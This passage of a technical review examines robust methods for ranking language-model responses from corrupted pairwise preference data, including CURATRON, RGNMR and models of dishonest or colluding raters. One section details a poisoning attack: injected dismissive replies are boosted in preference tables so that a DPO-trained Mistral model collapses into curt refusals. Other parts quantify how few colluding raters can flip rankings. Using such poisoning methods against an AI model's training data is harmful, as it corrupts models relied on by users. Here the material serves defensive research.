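If the user allows one suspect per row in the five-response example, the first step sets aside only A–E. The eight remaining comparisons then determine the correct table. The first step would also set aside an honest lead of 4, but the method can restore it later because it chooses the suspects again every round.

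*Nearly-optimal Robust Matrix Completion* (Cherapanamjeri, Gupta and Jain, 2016) stays closer to the alternating projections that CURATRON uses for robust PCA. It mainly changes the refitting step, which adjusts the current low-rank table using only the observed entries. The proof uses a separate batch of observed entries for each round, so it requires more entries for higher accuracy.

The table compares the main conditions for square tables whose non-zero singular values are all equal, as they are under Bradley–Terry. It leaves out constants and uses the definition of μ from the earlier sections.

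| Method | Observed entries needed | Share of each row that can be false, in any position |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Jalali and colleagues | μ r n log⁶ n | p² / (μ r log⁴ n), including deliberate gaps |
| Yi and colleagues | μ² r² n log n | 1 / (μ r^1.5) |
| Cherapanamjeri and colleagues | μ² r² n log² n, times a factor for accuracy | 1 / (μ r) |

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues emphasise that their conditions depend much less than those of Yi and colleagues on the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest non-zero one. This ratio is 1 for Bradley–Terry data, so the weaker dependence gives no advantage. The difference in tolerated corruption is also small at matrix rank 2, a factor of about 1.4 ignoring constants.

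Both results allow false entries of any size, which makes them much stronger than Theorem 2 for CURATRON in that respect, but neither covers small collections. The first step of Yi and colleagues' method has a guarantee only if at most 1/(64μr) of each row is false. At matrix rank 2, this allows no false entries with fewer than 128 responses, or fewer than about 256 if the scores are evenly spaced. With fewer than about 68 responses, the method also requires more observed entries than the whole table contains, assuming evenly spaced scores and a constant of 1 in the requirement.

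Both theorems also assume that the adversary's choice of entries does not depend on which entries are observed. This is reasonable when a researcher samples entries from a finished table. On a public voting site, however, an attacker can see which match-ups have few votes and can vote on pairs that no one else has compared. If false votes fill entries that would otherwise be missing, they can make up a much larger share of the observed entries than of the full table.

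### A 2025 method

Vaknin Laufer and Nadler (2025), in *RGNMR*, assume a limit on the share of false entries among the *observed* entries in each row and column, which suits this kind of attack better. Their method also alternates between fitting and filtering. It fits U and V to the entries not marked as suspect, using a least-squares problem that approximates the effect of changing both tables at once. It then marks the k entries that fit worst as suspect and repeats.

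If k is too low, some false entries stay in the fit, and if it is far too high, too few comparisons remain to determine the table. Vaknin Laufer and Nadler find k by a binary search that checks whether the set of suspects stops changing. It usually does when k is no larger than the true number of false entries. When k is larger, the suspects must include some honest entries, and the choice among these keeps changing because their misfits are just rounding errors.

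That test may not work on preference data. With a finite number of votes, sampling noise gives honest entries misfits that are much larger than rounding errors and don't change at random from one round to the next. The set of suspects could therefore stop changing even when k is too high.

In simulations on 3,200 by 400 tables with matrix rank 5 and 5% of entries false, RGNMR recovered the table from significantly fewer observed entries than several older methods, including those of Yi and colleagues and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues. It also succeeded when the user overestimated the rank or when the singular values were very unequal, while the older methods generally failed in at least one of these cases. Under Bradley–Terry, the rank is known and the singular values are equal, so the main benefit would be needing fewer comparisons. However, the tests with an overestimated rank and with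 unequal singular values provided twelve observed entries for every free parameter in the table, and even a complete table of fifteen responses has only about four.

### Use on preference data

Yi and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, and Vaknin Laufer and Nadler tested their methods on simulated matrices and on separating backgrounds from moving objects in images or video, but none used preference data. Nguyen and colleagues suggest extending the method of Yi and colleagues to noisy data, but did not do so for CURATRON. The extension matters because the theorems of Yi and colleagues and of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues assume exact values for every honest entry, which vote shares cannot provide. *Bridging Convex and Nonconvex Optimization in Robust PCA* (2020) treats noise, outliers and missing data together, which is closer to the problem of ranking responses.

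If the data follow Bradley–Terry, the outlier regression of Xu and colleagues is a simpler option. It sums errors over only the compared pairs, so it needs no completion step. In the example with A–E reversed and A–B missing, it gives a non-zero correction only to A–E for any penalty λ below 4.27. At λ = 1, it estimates A's lead over B as 0.375, which has the right sign but is too small. Removing A–E and refitting the scores gives the correct lead of 1.

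## How well does the method work on language-model responses?

CURATRON's theorems do not cover small collections, so the support for using it on them comes from experiments. Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated items and on fifteen answers to one prompt. A later version of their paper adds a technique that uses artificial weak responses and a test in which they fine-tuned a language model on damaged and repaired data. In every experiment, they built the preference tables from known scores and then damaged them, so they could check each result against the original.

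### Five hundred simulated items

Nguyen and colleagues drew 500 Bradley–Terry scores from a normal distribution with standard deviation ν and calculated the log-odds matrix. With probability d/500, they corrupted each pair's log-odds by adding or subtracting, with equal chance, a number between 5 and 10. They varied d with ν fixed at 2, and varied ν with d fixed at 100, which corrupts a fifth of all pairs. No comparisons were missing, so they tested RORATRON, the version for complete tables.

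Averaged over five runs, RORATRON's error stayed low throughout and was lower than that of Rank Centrality, maximum likelihood and Borda count in every case. These results are given only as curves, without exact values. The theorem allows no altered entries with 500 items, so the test is good evidence that robust PCA can handle far more corruption than the theorem guarantees.

The comparison is weaker evidence that robust PCA is needed. The corruptions have random signs, so the boosts and penalties for each item largely cancel out. With ν at 2 and d at 100, they reverse only about one pair in ten. By a rough calculation that ignores sampling noise, Copeland ranking on the unfiltered table would put about 2% of pairs in the wrong order. Plain Copeland is the obvious baseline because RORATRON itself ends with Copeland ranking, but the comparison omits it. It also omits methods built to resist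 outliers, such as the regression of Xu and colleagues. A harder test would use an adversary who pushes all of one item's altered comparisons in the same direction.

The paper mentions sampling a fixed number of votes per pair, K, but does not give its value, which could matter a great deal. When ν is 2, about 8% of pairs have a lead above 5, and in those pairs the better item wins more than 99% of votes. Unless K is very large, many of these pairs will have unanimous votes, which produce infinite log-odds.

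### Fifteen answers to one prompt

MT-Bench is a set of 80 test prompts with stored answers from many models. Nguyen and colleagues took six of the stored answers to its first prompt, which asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and collected nine more from models such as Llama 2, Mixtral and Gemini Pro. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rated all fifteen answers together, each between 0 and 1. The researchers used these ratings directly as Bradley–Terry scores.

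The marks run from 0.95 down to 0.20 in steps of 0.05, skipping only 0.25. This even spacing suggests that GPT-4 Turbo ranked the answers and then spread the marks out, rather than estimating how strongly a rater would prefer one answer to another. As Bradley–Terry scores, the marks imply that the best answer beats the worst 67.9% of the time and that most answers beat the next one down 51.25% of the time.

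The researchers then deleted a random share of the 105 pairs and corrupted another random share. They changed the method of corruption between versions of the paper. In the 2024 workshop versions, they describe adding a random number between −5 and 5 to the probability. The result would fall outside the range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and have no log-odds, so the program must have clipped these values or added the numbers to the log-odds instead. Either way, most false entries would stand out, because no uncorrupted lead in the table exceeds 0.75.

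The later version draws false values between 0.269 and 0.731, the lowest and highest probabilities possible when scores lie between 0 and 1. These values are described both as replacing entries in the table and as being added to them. Replacement is more plausible, since addition would often give a probability above 1. If so, the false entries fall within the normal range and are harder to spot, but about half of them leave the winner of the pair unchanged.

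| | June 2024 workshop version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Range of corrupting values | −5 to 5 | 0.269 to 0.731 |
| Share of pairs needed for exact recovery, with none corrupted | 50–55% | about 60% |
| Table error with corruption only | about 6%, with 35% of pairs corrupted | 0%, with 10% corrupted |
| Table error with both problems | about 4%, with 15% missing and 15% corrupted | about 1%, with 10% missing and 10% corrupted |

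The errors in the table are normalised Frobenius errors. The lower errors in the later version do not show that the algorithm improved, because the two versions report different kinds and shares of corruption. The change in corruption cannot explain why exact recovery needs more pairs in the later version, because the exact-recovery row involves no corruption.

The reported error of 1% is a real improvement on the unrepaired table, which has an error of about 10% if false values replace 10% of the entries and 0.5 fills another 10%. Fitting a rank-2 matrix by least squares would reduce the error only to about 5%, so the robust PCA step seems to have found false entries. The code therefore probably differs from the printed algorithm, which can leave that step with nothing to remove.

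The larger errors in the workshop version are less reassuring, because a table filled entirely with 0.5s has an error of only about 15%. At an error of 4%, a cell is typically off by about 0.02, and a change of 0.0125 is enough to swap two neighbouring answers in the ranking.

According to an appendix to the later version, the researchers used five random seeds to generate preference matrices for the five runs, but a single seed for the deletions and corruptions. The five runs therefore appear to share one pattern of deletions and corruptions, and to use generated matrices instead of the GPT-4 Turbo marks. Patterns can vary greatly in difficulty, because a few corruptions do more harm when they fall on the same response than when they are spread out. An average over many patterns would be more informative.

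### Artificial weak responses

To improve recovery, the later version adds fifteen imaginary responses that are worse than all the real ones. They could stand for blank or nonsensical answers, but nobody has to write or judge them. The researchers set the probability that a real response beats an imaginary one to 0.731 (log-odds of 1), and the probability that one imaginary response beats another to 0.5 (log-odds of 0).

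The gains are large.

| | Without weak responses | With fifteen weak responses |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pairs only, exact recovery | 40% missing | 70% missing |
| Corrupted pairs only, 0% table error | 10% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
| Both problems | about 1% error, with 10% missing and 10% corrupted | about 2% error, with 20% missing and 20% corrupted |

On the Hawaii prompt, with 15% of pairs missing and 15% corrupted, the researchers recovered the original table when they included the weak responses but did less well when they left them out.

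A small example shows how invented data can help. It starts with five responses, A to E, with scores 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and adds one weak response, Z. These are three columns of the enlarged log-odds matrix:

| | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B** | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **C** | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| **D** | −3 | −2 | 1 |
| **E** | −4 | −3 | 1 |
| **Z** | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Column Z equals column B minus column A, and columns C, D and E are still combinations of A and B, so the matrix rank stays at 2. Each weak response the researchers add contributes another clean copy of a pattern already in the true matrix.

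That pattern carries useful information. For A, B, E and Z, the equation used earlier to fill in a missing comparison is

L_AB × L_EZ − L_AE × L_BZ + L_AZ × L_BE = 0.

Since A, B and E all lead Z by 1, this becomes

L_AE = L_AB + L_BE.

This is the Bradley–Terry rule that leads add up, which general low-rank completion does not require. Including the weak responses in effect makes the low-rank algorithm apply this rule to the real responses. Any nonzero constant lead would have the same effect.

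The enlarged table also suits robust PCA better. For the Hawaii scores, its incoherence falls from 2.1 to about 1.15 by the definition used in earlier sections, so no single response dominates. The CURATRON paper defines incoherence as the square root of that quantity, which falls from 1.45 to 1.07. Of the enlarged table's 435 pairs, 330 are artificial and correct by construction. If an adversary corrupts 40% of the 105 real pairs, less than 10% of the enlarged table is corrupted.

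A researcher who assumes the Bradley–Terry model can get the main benefit without inventing any responses. With exact probabilities, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit recovers every score whenever the compared pairs link all the responses, directly or indirectly. For fifteen responses, a random 40% of the pairs does this about 99% of the time, and a random 30% about 90% of the time. An ordinary fit would therefore do about as well as the best result with weak responses, which was exact recovery from 30% of pairs.

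However, the weak responses should not go into a Bradley–Terry fit. A real weak response would lose to A by more than it loses to E, but Z loses to both by 1. The leads around the triangle A, B, Z add up to 1 instead of 0, so a method that looks for triangles with nonzero sums would report false entries where there are none. The technique would also do harm if the real preferences had low rank without following Bradley–Terry, because it would impose a rule that doesn't hold for them.

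### Votes instead of exact probabilities

In every test with fifteen responses, the algorithm receives exact probabilities in the cells the researchers left intact. Real datasets contain votes instead, and the scores in this experiment are so close together that votes are a poor substitute for these probabilities.

Two neighbouring answers differ by 0.05, so the better one wins 51.25% of votes on average. The share of K votes that it wins has a typical error of about 0.5/√K. For the majority to favour the better answer with 95% probability, the margin of 0.0125 has to be 1.645 times that error:

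K = (1.645 × 0.5 / 0.0125)² ≈ 4,300.

| Votes per pair | Chance that the majority favours the better neighbour | Typical error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 0.63 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 79% | 0.06 |
| 4,300 | 95% | 0.03 |

At 4,300 votes for each of the 105 pairs, ranking fifteen answers to a single prompt would take about 450,000 votes. That is almost twice the 240,000 votes that Chatbot Arena had collected on all its models by January 2024. A Bradley–Terry fit to the complete table would need about 590 votes per pair, or 62,000 in total, to separate two neighbouring answers with the same confidence. It needs fewer because it combines the direct comparison of two answers with their results against the other thirteen.

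Noise also makes false entries harder to find. In the later version, if false values replace the true ones, a corrupted entry is typically about 0.65 away from its true log-odds. With ten votes per pair, uncorrupted entries are off by about as much, so a filter can barely tell the two apart. With 100 votes, it could find the largest corruptions, but many would still look like ordinary noise.

With exact probabilities, even a very simple method can work despite heavy corruption. For any two of the fifteen responses, thirteen indirect routes give the lead of one over the other, each through a different third response. If random values replace 40% of the pairs, an average of about five routes still contain no false values. Those five give exactly the same lead, while the other routes almost never match one another. The most common value is therefore nearly always correct, so the 0% error with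 40% of pairs corrupted is much easier to achieve than it sounds. This simple method doesn't work with votes, because no two uncorrupted routes give exactly the same lead.

The gaps are small partly because the choice of scale was arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo's marks don't imply that a rater would prefer an answer marked 0.95 to one marked 0.90 only 51.25% of the time. Multiplying every mark by ten would raise this to 62%, and about 40 votes would be enough to separate the two answers. But the best answer would then beat the worst 99.9% of the time, and unanimous votes would become a problem. A realistic test would estimate the scale from actual votes, then give the algorithm simulated votes instead of probabilities.

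### Fine-tuning on damaged and repaired data

The later version also tests whether a repaired ranking leads to a better language model. This is the only CURATRON experiment that measures an effect on training.

The researchers used answers from 34 models to all 80 MT-Bench prompts. GPT-4 had rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers divided these ratings by ten to get Bradley–Terry scores. Then, acting as the adversary, they added five short, dismissive replies for each prompt, such as one telling the user to find the information elsewhere. They gave each new reply the average score of the existing answers to start with, because they assumed a data-collection system would treat it as ordinary until raters had judged it.

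Next, they altered two groups of comparisons. They gave each dismissive reply a probability between 0.7 and 0.731 of beating each of a random 45% of the existing answers. They also lowered the probability that each of the best 30% of existing answers would beat 35% of the rest, mostly the worst ones, to between 0.5 and 0.55 per comparison. For 34 answers, this changes about a fifth of all pairs.

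The researchers used RORATRON with the artificial weak responses to repair the tables. They drew 21 training pairs per prompt from each of the original, corrupted and recovered rankings, matching the top three answers with the 21 lowest as described earlier. This gave about 1,680 pairs in total.

They trained on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It gives each answer y a score

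s(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained would write y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for the starting model, and β, here 0.1, controls the strength of the effect. Training reduces log(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)), where s_w is the score of the preferred answer and s_l is the score of the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The loss is large when the model gives the preferred answer little chance of winning, so training makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

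The starting model was a compressed version of Mistral 7B that already had some training in following instructions. The researchers trained it once on each dataset, then tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one it had written itself. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

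| Training data | Length-controlled win rate | Standard error | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.20% | 0.44 | 1,725 |
| Corrupted | 0.00% | 0.00 | 170 |
| Recovered | 10.84% | 0.53 | 1,718 |

The model trained on corrupted data mostly gave brief refusals, such as "I don't have the patience for this right now." It had learned the style of the injected replies without copying them word for word. The drop from 8.20% to zero, with answers a tenth as long, is far too large to be due to chance. The test shows that a small set of bad replies can ruin a model if they reach the top of the rankings used for training.

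The recovered data prevented this collapse, but its higher score does not mean that it was better than the original data. The gap of 2.64 percentage points is almost four times its standard error of 0.69, so the choice of benchmark questions is unlikely to explain it. But the standard error does not include differences between training runs. With one run per dataset, the gap might come from the random pairing of answers or from chance variation in training. Ties may also contribute, because if GPT-4 gave mostly whole-number ratings, many of the 34 answers must have shared a rating, and the choice of the top three was partly arbitrary.

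Alternatively, the dismissive replies may have helped. If they stayed in the recovered dataset with average scores, and about half of the original answers scored above average, four of the five would fall among the 21 lowest. The model would then learn from several pairs per prompt that a full answer is better than a curt refusal, which it could not learn from the original data. Counting these pairs or repeating each condition with several random seeds would test this explanation. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

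The researchers also do not report the model's score before this training. They expected little improvement from only 80 prompts, so most of the 8.20% may reflect what the model could already do. If so, a developer who noticed the tampering and skipped the training might have done about as well as one who repaired the data. Simpler defences, such as removing very short answers or ranking the corrupted tables by maximum likelihood, would also be useful comparisons.

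The attack was fairly easy to detect. Every table had a rank of exactly 2 before the corruption, so the researchers' check for a higher rank flagged all 80 prompts. Sampling noise would make honest votes fail the same check unless the researchers set a noise threshold. The false entries that favoured the dismissive replies also stood out. They correspond to leads of 0.85 to 1, but if the average rating is 0.6, a reply with that score can honestly lead another by at most 0.5. The change to the best answers would not affect Copeland ranking wherever they were already ahead, because Copeland counts any probability above 0.5 as a win.

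The adversary altered 45% of each dismissive reply's comparisons with existing answers. Recovery becomes impossible when a consistent attack on one response alters half of its comparisons. The remaining comparisons came from the provisional average score, so even perfect filtering would leave the dismissive replies in the middle of the ranking. In a real collection, those comparisons would come from people who had read the replies and could vote against them.

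## What if the raters themselves are dishonest?

The filters described so far often miss dishonest raters, because a small group can shift every entry slightly or shift all the entries for one response.

### How many dishonest raters does it take?

Let ε be the share of votes on each pair that come from dishonest raters. Suppose each of them forms an honest preference and then reports the opposite. If the better response wins an honest vote with probability p, its recorded share becomes

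(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

The order therefore stays the same as long as ε, the fraction of dishonest raters, is below one half. Dishonest votes multiply the margins by 1 − 2ε while the sampling noise stays about the same, so an operator needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many votes. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of raters are dishonest, and 25 times when 40% are.

Raters who know the true order can do more harm than raters who reverse their honest preferences, because the latter sometimes vote for the better response by accident. If the informed raters always vote for the worse response, the better response's recorded share is (1 − ε)p, which falls below one half once ε exceeds 1 − 1/(2p).

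The same threshold applies to a group that always votes for one favourite. If the favourite would win an honest vote with probability q, the group raises the favourite's expected share of the votes to q + ε(1 − q), which passes one half once ε exceeds (½ − q)/(1 − q).

| Lead of the better response | Its share of honest votes | Dishonest share needed if raters reverse their preferences | Dishonest share needed if raters always vote for the worse response |
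|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 51.25% | 50% | 2.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 50% | 31.6% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 50% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 50% | 49.1% |

Close pairs are therefore easy to reverse. Given the fifteen scores from the CURATRON paper's single-prompt experiment, a group with 2.4% of the votes could move its favourite answer above the one ranked just ahead of it. With just over 26%, it could move the worst answer to the top of the Copeland ranking.

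A group of raters who favour one of the n responses changes only n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, but these are all the comparisons that include that response. Robust PCA requires a limit on the number of false entries in each row of the comparison matrix, and this attack fills a whole row with false entries.

### What averaging throws away

Individual votes can help identify dishonest raters. Suppose a rater judges all ten pairs among A to E, the five responses with scores from 2 to −2. An honest rater agrees with the true order on 8.5 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1, while a rater who reverses every preference agrees on only 1.5 on average. Ten votes from each rater make the two kinds easy to tell apart. Averaging the votes across raters hides this difference, because the reversed votes only move the table's entries closer to one half.

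Dishonest raters are much harder to identify when the responses are close in quality. On the fifteen answers from the single-prompt experiment, an honest rater who judged all 105 pairs would agree with the true order on about 60, and a rater who reversed every preference would agree on about 45. These counts typically vary by 5, so the two groups overlap even after 105 votes each, and ten votes would give almost no evidence of which group a rater belongs to.

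### Raters who reverse their preferences

Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, study the first kind of dishonesty, in which a share ε of votes are the reverse of honest preferences. They aim to find the best k items rather than the full order.

If the operator knows ε, vote shares are enough. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Correct each recorded share Y by replacing it with (Y − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.2, this turns the 0.639 for A against B back into 0.731.
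2. Run Rank Centrality on half of the compared pairs to get starting scores.
3. Use the other half to refine the scores. Each round finds the maximum-likelihood value of every score with the others held fixed, and adopts it only if it differs from the current score by more than a threshold, which shrinks from round to round.

Suh and colleagues prove that this identifies the top k from a total number of votes proportional to

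n log n / ((1 − 2ε)² Δ_k²),

where Δ_k is the gap at the cut-off, as defined earlier for top-k ranking. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. If the bad raters vote at random instead, (1 − ε)² replaces (1 − 2ε)². At 20%, careless raters thus raise the cost by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 2.8 for raters who reverse their preferences.

An operator is unlikely to know ε, and when it is unknown, the proven bound rises to n log² n / ((1 − 2ε)⁴ Δ_k⁴). With 40% dishonest votes, the penalty factor is 625, compared with 25 when ε is known. The method estimates ε from patterns in the votes on two or three pairs at a time. These patterns are informative only if the same rater cast the votes, so the records must link each rater's votes. The version for known ε can work from averages.

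The averages do contain some information about ε if the true preferences follow Bradley–Terry, because A's true lead over C then equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. With 20% of votes reversed, those two smaller leads both appear as 0.57, for a total of 1.14, but A's lead over C appears as 0.99. A researcher could look for the value of ε that makes the corrected leads add up. This would take many votes, and it would fail for close responses, whose shrunken leads still add up almost exactly.

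Suh and colleagues simulated the task of finding the top ten of 1,000 items, with each item compared with about 41 others. As ε approached one half, the number of votes needed for a 99% success rate followed 1/(1 − 2ε)² almost exactly. These simulations covered only the version with ε known. The more realistic version, with ε unknown, has a theorem but was not tested because it needed too much computer storage.

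### A separate accuracy for each rater

Real raters differ, and some are careless without being dishonest. CrowdBT, a model from 2013, gives each rater u a reliability η_u. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, write it as

probability that u prefers i to j = η_u P_ij + (1 − η_u) P_ji.

A value of 1 describes an honest rater, ½ a coin-flipper, and 0 someone who reverses every preference. Jin and colleagues propose a different model, in which each rater has an accuracy γ_u that multiplies the score difference. In its Bradley–Terry form, the probability becomes

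1 / (1 + e^(−γ_u(θ_i − θ_j))).

γ_u is large for accurate raters, near zero for guessers, and negative for raters who reverse their preferences. The models differ most on easy pairs. A CrowdBT rater with η_u = 0.8 gets A–B wrong 36% of the time and the obvious A–E wrong 21% of the time. A rater with γ_u = 0.5 gets A–B wrong 38% of the time but A–E only 12%. The first rater is like someone who sometimes clicks without reading, and the second is like someone who has trouble with fine distinctions.

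To fit the second model, Jin and colleagues start with equal scores and an accuracy of 1 for everyone. They then alternate between adjusting the scores and the accuracies in small steps, each of which improves the fit to the votes. Once a rater's accuracy turns negative, the algorithm reverses that rater's votes, which makes a well-informed liar as useful as a well-informed honest rater.

The votes alone can't show whether the ranking is upside down, because changing the sign of every score and every accuracy reverses the ranking but leaves the model's fit unchanged. Starting every rater at an accuracy of 1 amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy.

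The theory applies only when the starting values are close enough to the truth. In that case, the squared error shrinks to the order of n² log(mn²)/(mk), for m raters who cast k votes each. Jin and colleagues have not proved that their usual starting point is close enough, and they leave this to future work.

### Results when a third of raters are adversarial

Jin and colleagues simulated nine raters and twenty items, with three raters in one accuracy group and six in the other. In the adversarial runs, one rater from the first group and two from the second had negative accuracy. The table gives Kendall's tau, averaged over 100 runs. "Bradley–Terry" means a fit that treats all raters alike.

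| Average votes per rater | Accuracy of the two groups | Bradley–Terry, all honest | Bradley–Terry, a third adversarial | CrowdBT, a third adversarial | Jin and colleagues' model, a third adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 304 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.933 | 0.725 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 304 | 10 and 0.25 | 0.879 | 0.614 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| 76 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.820 | 0.498 | 0.803 | 0.807 |
| 76 | 5 and 0.25 | 0.663 | 0.305 | 0.712 | 0.709 |
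| 76 | 2.5 and 0.25 | 0.575 | 0.246 | 0.613 | 0.614 |

In the first row, the adversaries raise the ordinary fit's pair error from 3% to 14%. CrowdBT and the newer model, which both estimate rater reliability, do as well despite the adversaries as the ordinary fit does on honest votes. The two models are nearly equal throughout, so most of the benefit comes from estimating reliability rather than from the choice of model.

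In the fourth row, the result for Jin and colleagues' model varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.380, compared with 0.051 when everyone is honest. If about six of the 100 runs produced an upside-down ranking and the rest were normal, the average and standard deviation would almost exactly match the reported values. The ambiguity about signs is the likely cause. With few votes and many weak raters, the liars can dominate the early steps by chance, and the algorithm then interprets the honest raters' votes in reverse.

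The simulated adversaries also behave exactly as the models assume. The tests on real data had no planted adversaries, and the gains there were small. In one test, 199 online workers compared the populations of fifteen countries. The ordinary fit put 13 of the 105 pairs in the wrong order, CrowdBT 12 and the newer model 11. In the other, 624 workers compared the reading difficulty of 490 text excerpts, and tau was 0.347 with the ordinary fit, 0.374 with CrowdBT and 0.376 with the newer model. These are each method's best results over several settings of a tuning parameter, and choosing the best setting this way requires knowing the correct ranking.

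Neither model describes a rater who is honest except about one favourite. Suppose such a rater judges all ten pairs among A to E and votes for E whenever it appears. If the other raters have already fixed the scores, the newer model would give this rater an accuracy of about −0.1 and the votes almost no weight. With fifty responses evenly spaced over the same range, only 49 of the 1,225 pairs would include the favourite. If the favourite were the worst response, the rater's accuracy would be about 0.75, and the false votes would get almost full weight.

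### An adversary who chooses the comparisons

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumptions about how the adversary votes. The adversary sees the true scores and the honest results, then alters some comparisons, deletes others and invents new ones, but can affect only a limited number of pairs. The method needs no information about individual raters.

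They first identify when anyone could recover the true scores, even with unlimited votes on each pair. However one divides the responses into two groups, more than half of the comparisons between the groups must be honest. This majority condition is necessary because, as in the earlier two-group attack on a complete table, two sets of scores can fit equally well if half of the comparisons between the groups are false.

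In their example, five items have w values (e^θ) of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and raters have compared seven of the ten pairs. The adversary changes only the three comparisons that pair one of the first two items with one of the other three. The altered data fit w values of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so there is no inconsistency by which to detect the attack. The worst item now ranks second and the best ranks third.

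If the compared pairs are random and numerous enough, the majority condition becomes a limit for each response, and recovery is possible while fewer than a quarter of each response's comparisons are corrupt. An adversary who can corrupt more than a quarter can make recovery impossible. The limit is the same for the complete tables considered earlier. But comparisons in real collections are often far from random. Agarwal and colleagues found that two datasets from earlier research contained groups of items so weakly linked to the rest that one false comparison could break the majority condition.

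Their algorithm extends the triangle test to longer loops, because sparse data contain few triangles. A loop is inconsistent if its leads are far from adding up to zero. The algorithm gives each comparison e a suspicion x_e between 0 and 1 and solves a *linear program*, an optimisation problem with only linear formulas:

- Make the total suspicion as small as possible.
- Give the comparisons in every inconsistent short loop a combined suspicion of at least 1.
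- Keep the combined suspicion of each response's comparisons below a set share of their number.

The algorithm deletes comparisons with high suspicion, then uses the remaining comparisons to rank the responses with a method similar to Rank Centrality. In the five-response table with A–E reversed, every inconsistent loop contains A–E. If the limit for each response is loose enough to allow one false comparison, the program gives A–E a suspicion of 1 and every other pair a suspicion of 0.

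The theorem allows the adversary to corrupt a share of each response's comparisons up to

log(d) / (125 log n),

where d is the average number of opponents. Within this limit, the error shrinks with the number of votes as fast as it would with no adversary. But the share is never above 1/125, even in a complete table, so the theorem allows no false comparison with fewer than 126 responses. This is far below the quarter at which recovery becomes impossible.

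The experiments suggest that the algorithm can handle much more. Agarwal and colleagues simulated 50 items, each compared with about eight others, with about 1,600 votes per pair. The adversary made half of the items look much worse by falsifying comparisons between the two halves. As the corrupted share increased from 5% to 25%, the errors of two ordinary methods rose steadily, while the new method's error stayed level until the share became large. The results were similar when the researchers added false comparisons to two real datasets of complete rankings. None of the rival methods was designed to resist an attack, so the tests do not show whether the linear program works better than a simpler filter.

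This adversary model fits dishonest raters poorly. If 2% of raters are dishonest and each pair has 100 votes, about 87% of pairs contain at least one false vote. Under the model, the table entries for all those pairs count as corrupt, although most are only slightly wrong.

### Colluding raters and Byzantine Spectral Ranking

Computer scientists call participants *Byzantine* if they can behave in any way, including conspiring. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) considers a group of such raters who know the true scores, the honest votes and the ranking algorithm, and coordinate their answers.

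They first prove that if a fixed share of raters always vote for the worse item, the error of ordinary Rank Centrality stays above a fixed level for some sets of scores, however many votes the operator collects. By their formula, that level is at most 0.004 times the dishonest share, so the theorem does not show that the error is large.

Dishonest raters did serious damage in simulations. Datar and colleagues drew the w values of 200 items evenly between 1 and 100 and collected 100 votes on each compared pair. When about 30% of raters always voted for the worse item, Rank Centrality's tau fell to nearly 0, no better than a random order. The threshold given earlier explains why so few raters are enough. When 25% of raters are dishonest, the majority is wrong on every pair in which the better item's w is less than twice the other's, which is about half of all pairs.

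Their own algorithm removes suspicious raters before it runs Rank Centrality. For each response, it works as follows:

1. Choose a set of raters at random and ask each of them to compare the response with all of its opponents.
2. Pick a pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each opponent. Add up each rater's votes with those signs.
3. Find the median total, and mark the raters whose totals are far from it.
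4. If the number of marked raters is too large to be chance, remove their votes.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every possible pattern of signs.

The signs help detect raters whose lies would cancel out in a plain sum. Suppose raters compare C with A, B, D and E, and a win for C counts as 1 and a loss as 0. A typical honest rater answers 0, 0, 1, 1, and a liar who reverses every answer gives 1, 1, 0, 0. Both add up to 2. With the signs +, +, −, −, the honest rater's total is −2 and the liar's is +2.

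A response with 14 opponents has 16,384 patterns, and each additional opponent doubles that number. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups and checks the patterns within each group.

The algorithm keeps dishonest raters whose votes have little effect on the ranking, because removing them would also discard their useful votes on other pairs. It is therefore not designed to identify every dishonest rater.

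Datar and colleagues prove that the error approaches zero as the number of responses grows, provided that honest raters are in the majority and enough of them judge each response. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee this without an honest majority. Suppose half of the raters vote according to one set of scores and half according to another. The votes look the same whichever half is honest, so any algorithm must fail in one of the two cases. This argument assumes that the operator has only the votes. With a few raters trusted for other reasons, the operator could tell which half is honest.

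The guarantee is not useful in practice for realistic numbers of items. For the fast version, the bound on the relative error is at least 480 × √(log log n / log n), which drops below 1 only when log n exceeds three million. Datar and colleagues point out that, with the thresholds from the proof, the filter cannot mark anyone until there are about 10²¹ items. Below that, the algorithm is identical to Rank Centrality. Their experiments therefore use much lower thresholds, which the theorem does not cover.

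With the lower thresholds, the fast version beat Rank Centrality under all four simulated attacks. In the most effective attack against it, the dishonest raters agreed on a random order and voted by it every time. Even then, the fast version's error was about half that of Rank Centrality. Such raters are right on about half of the pairs by chance, which probably makes them harder to separate from honest raters than raters who are wrong on every pair.

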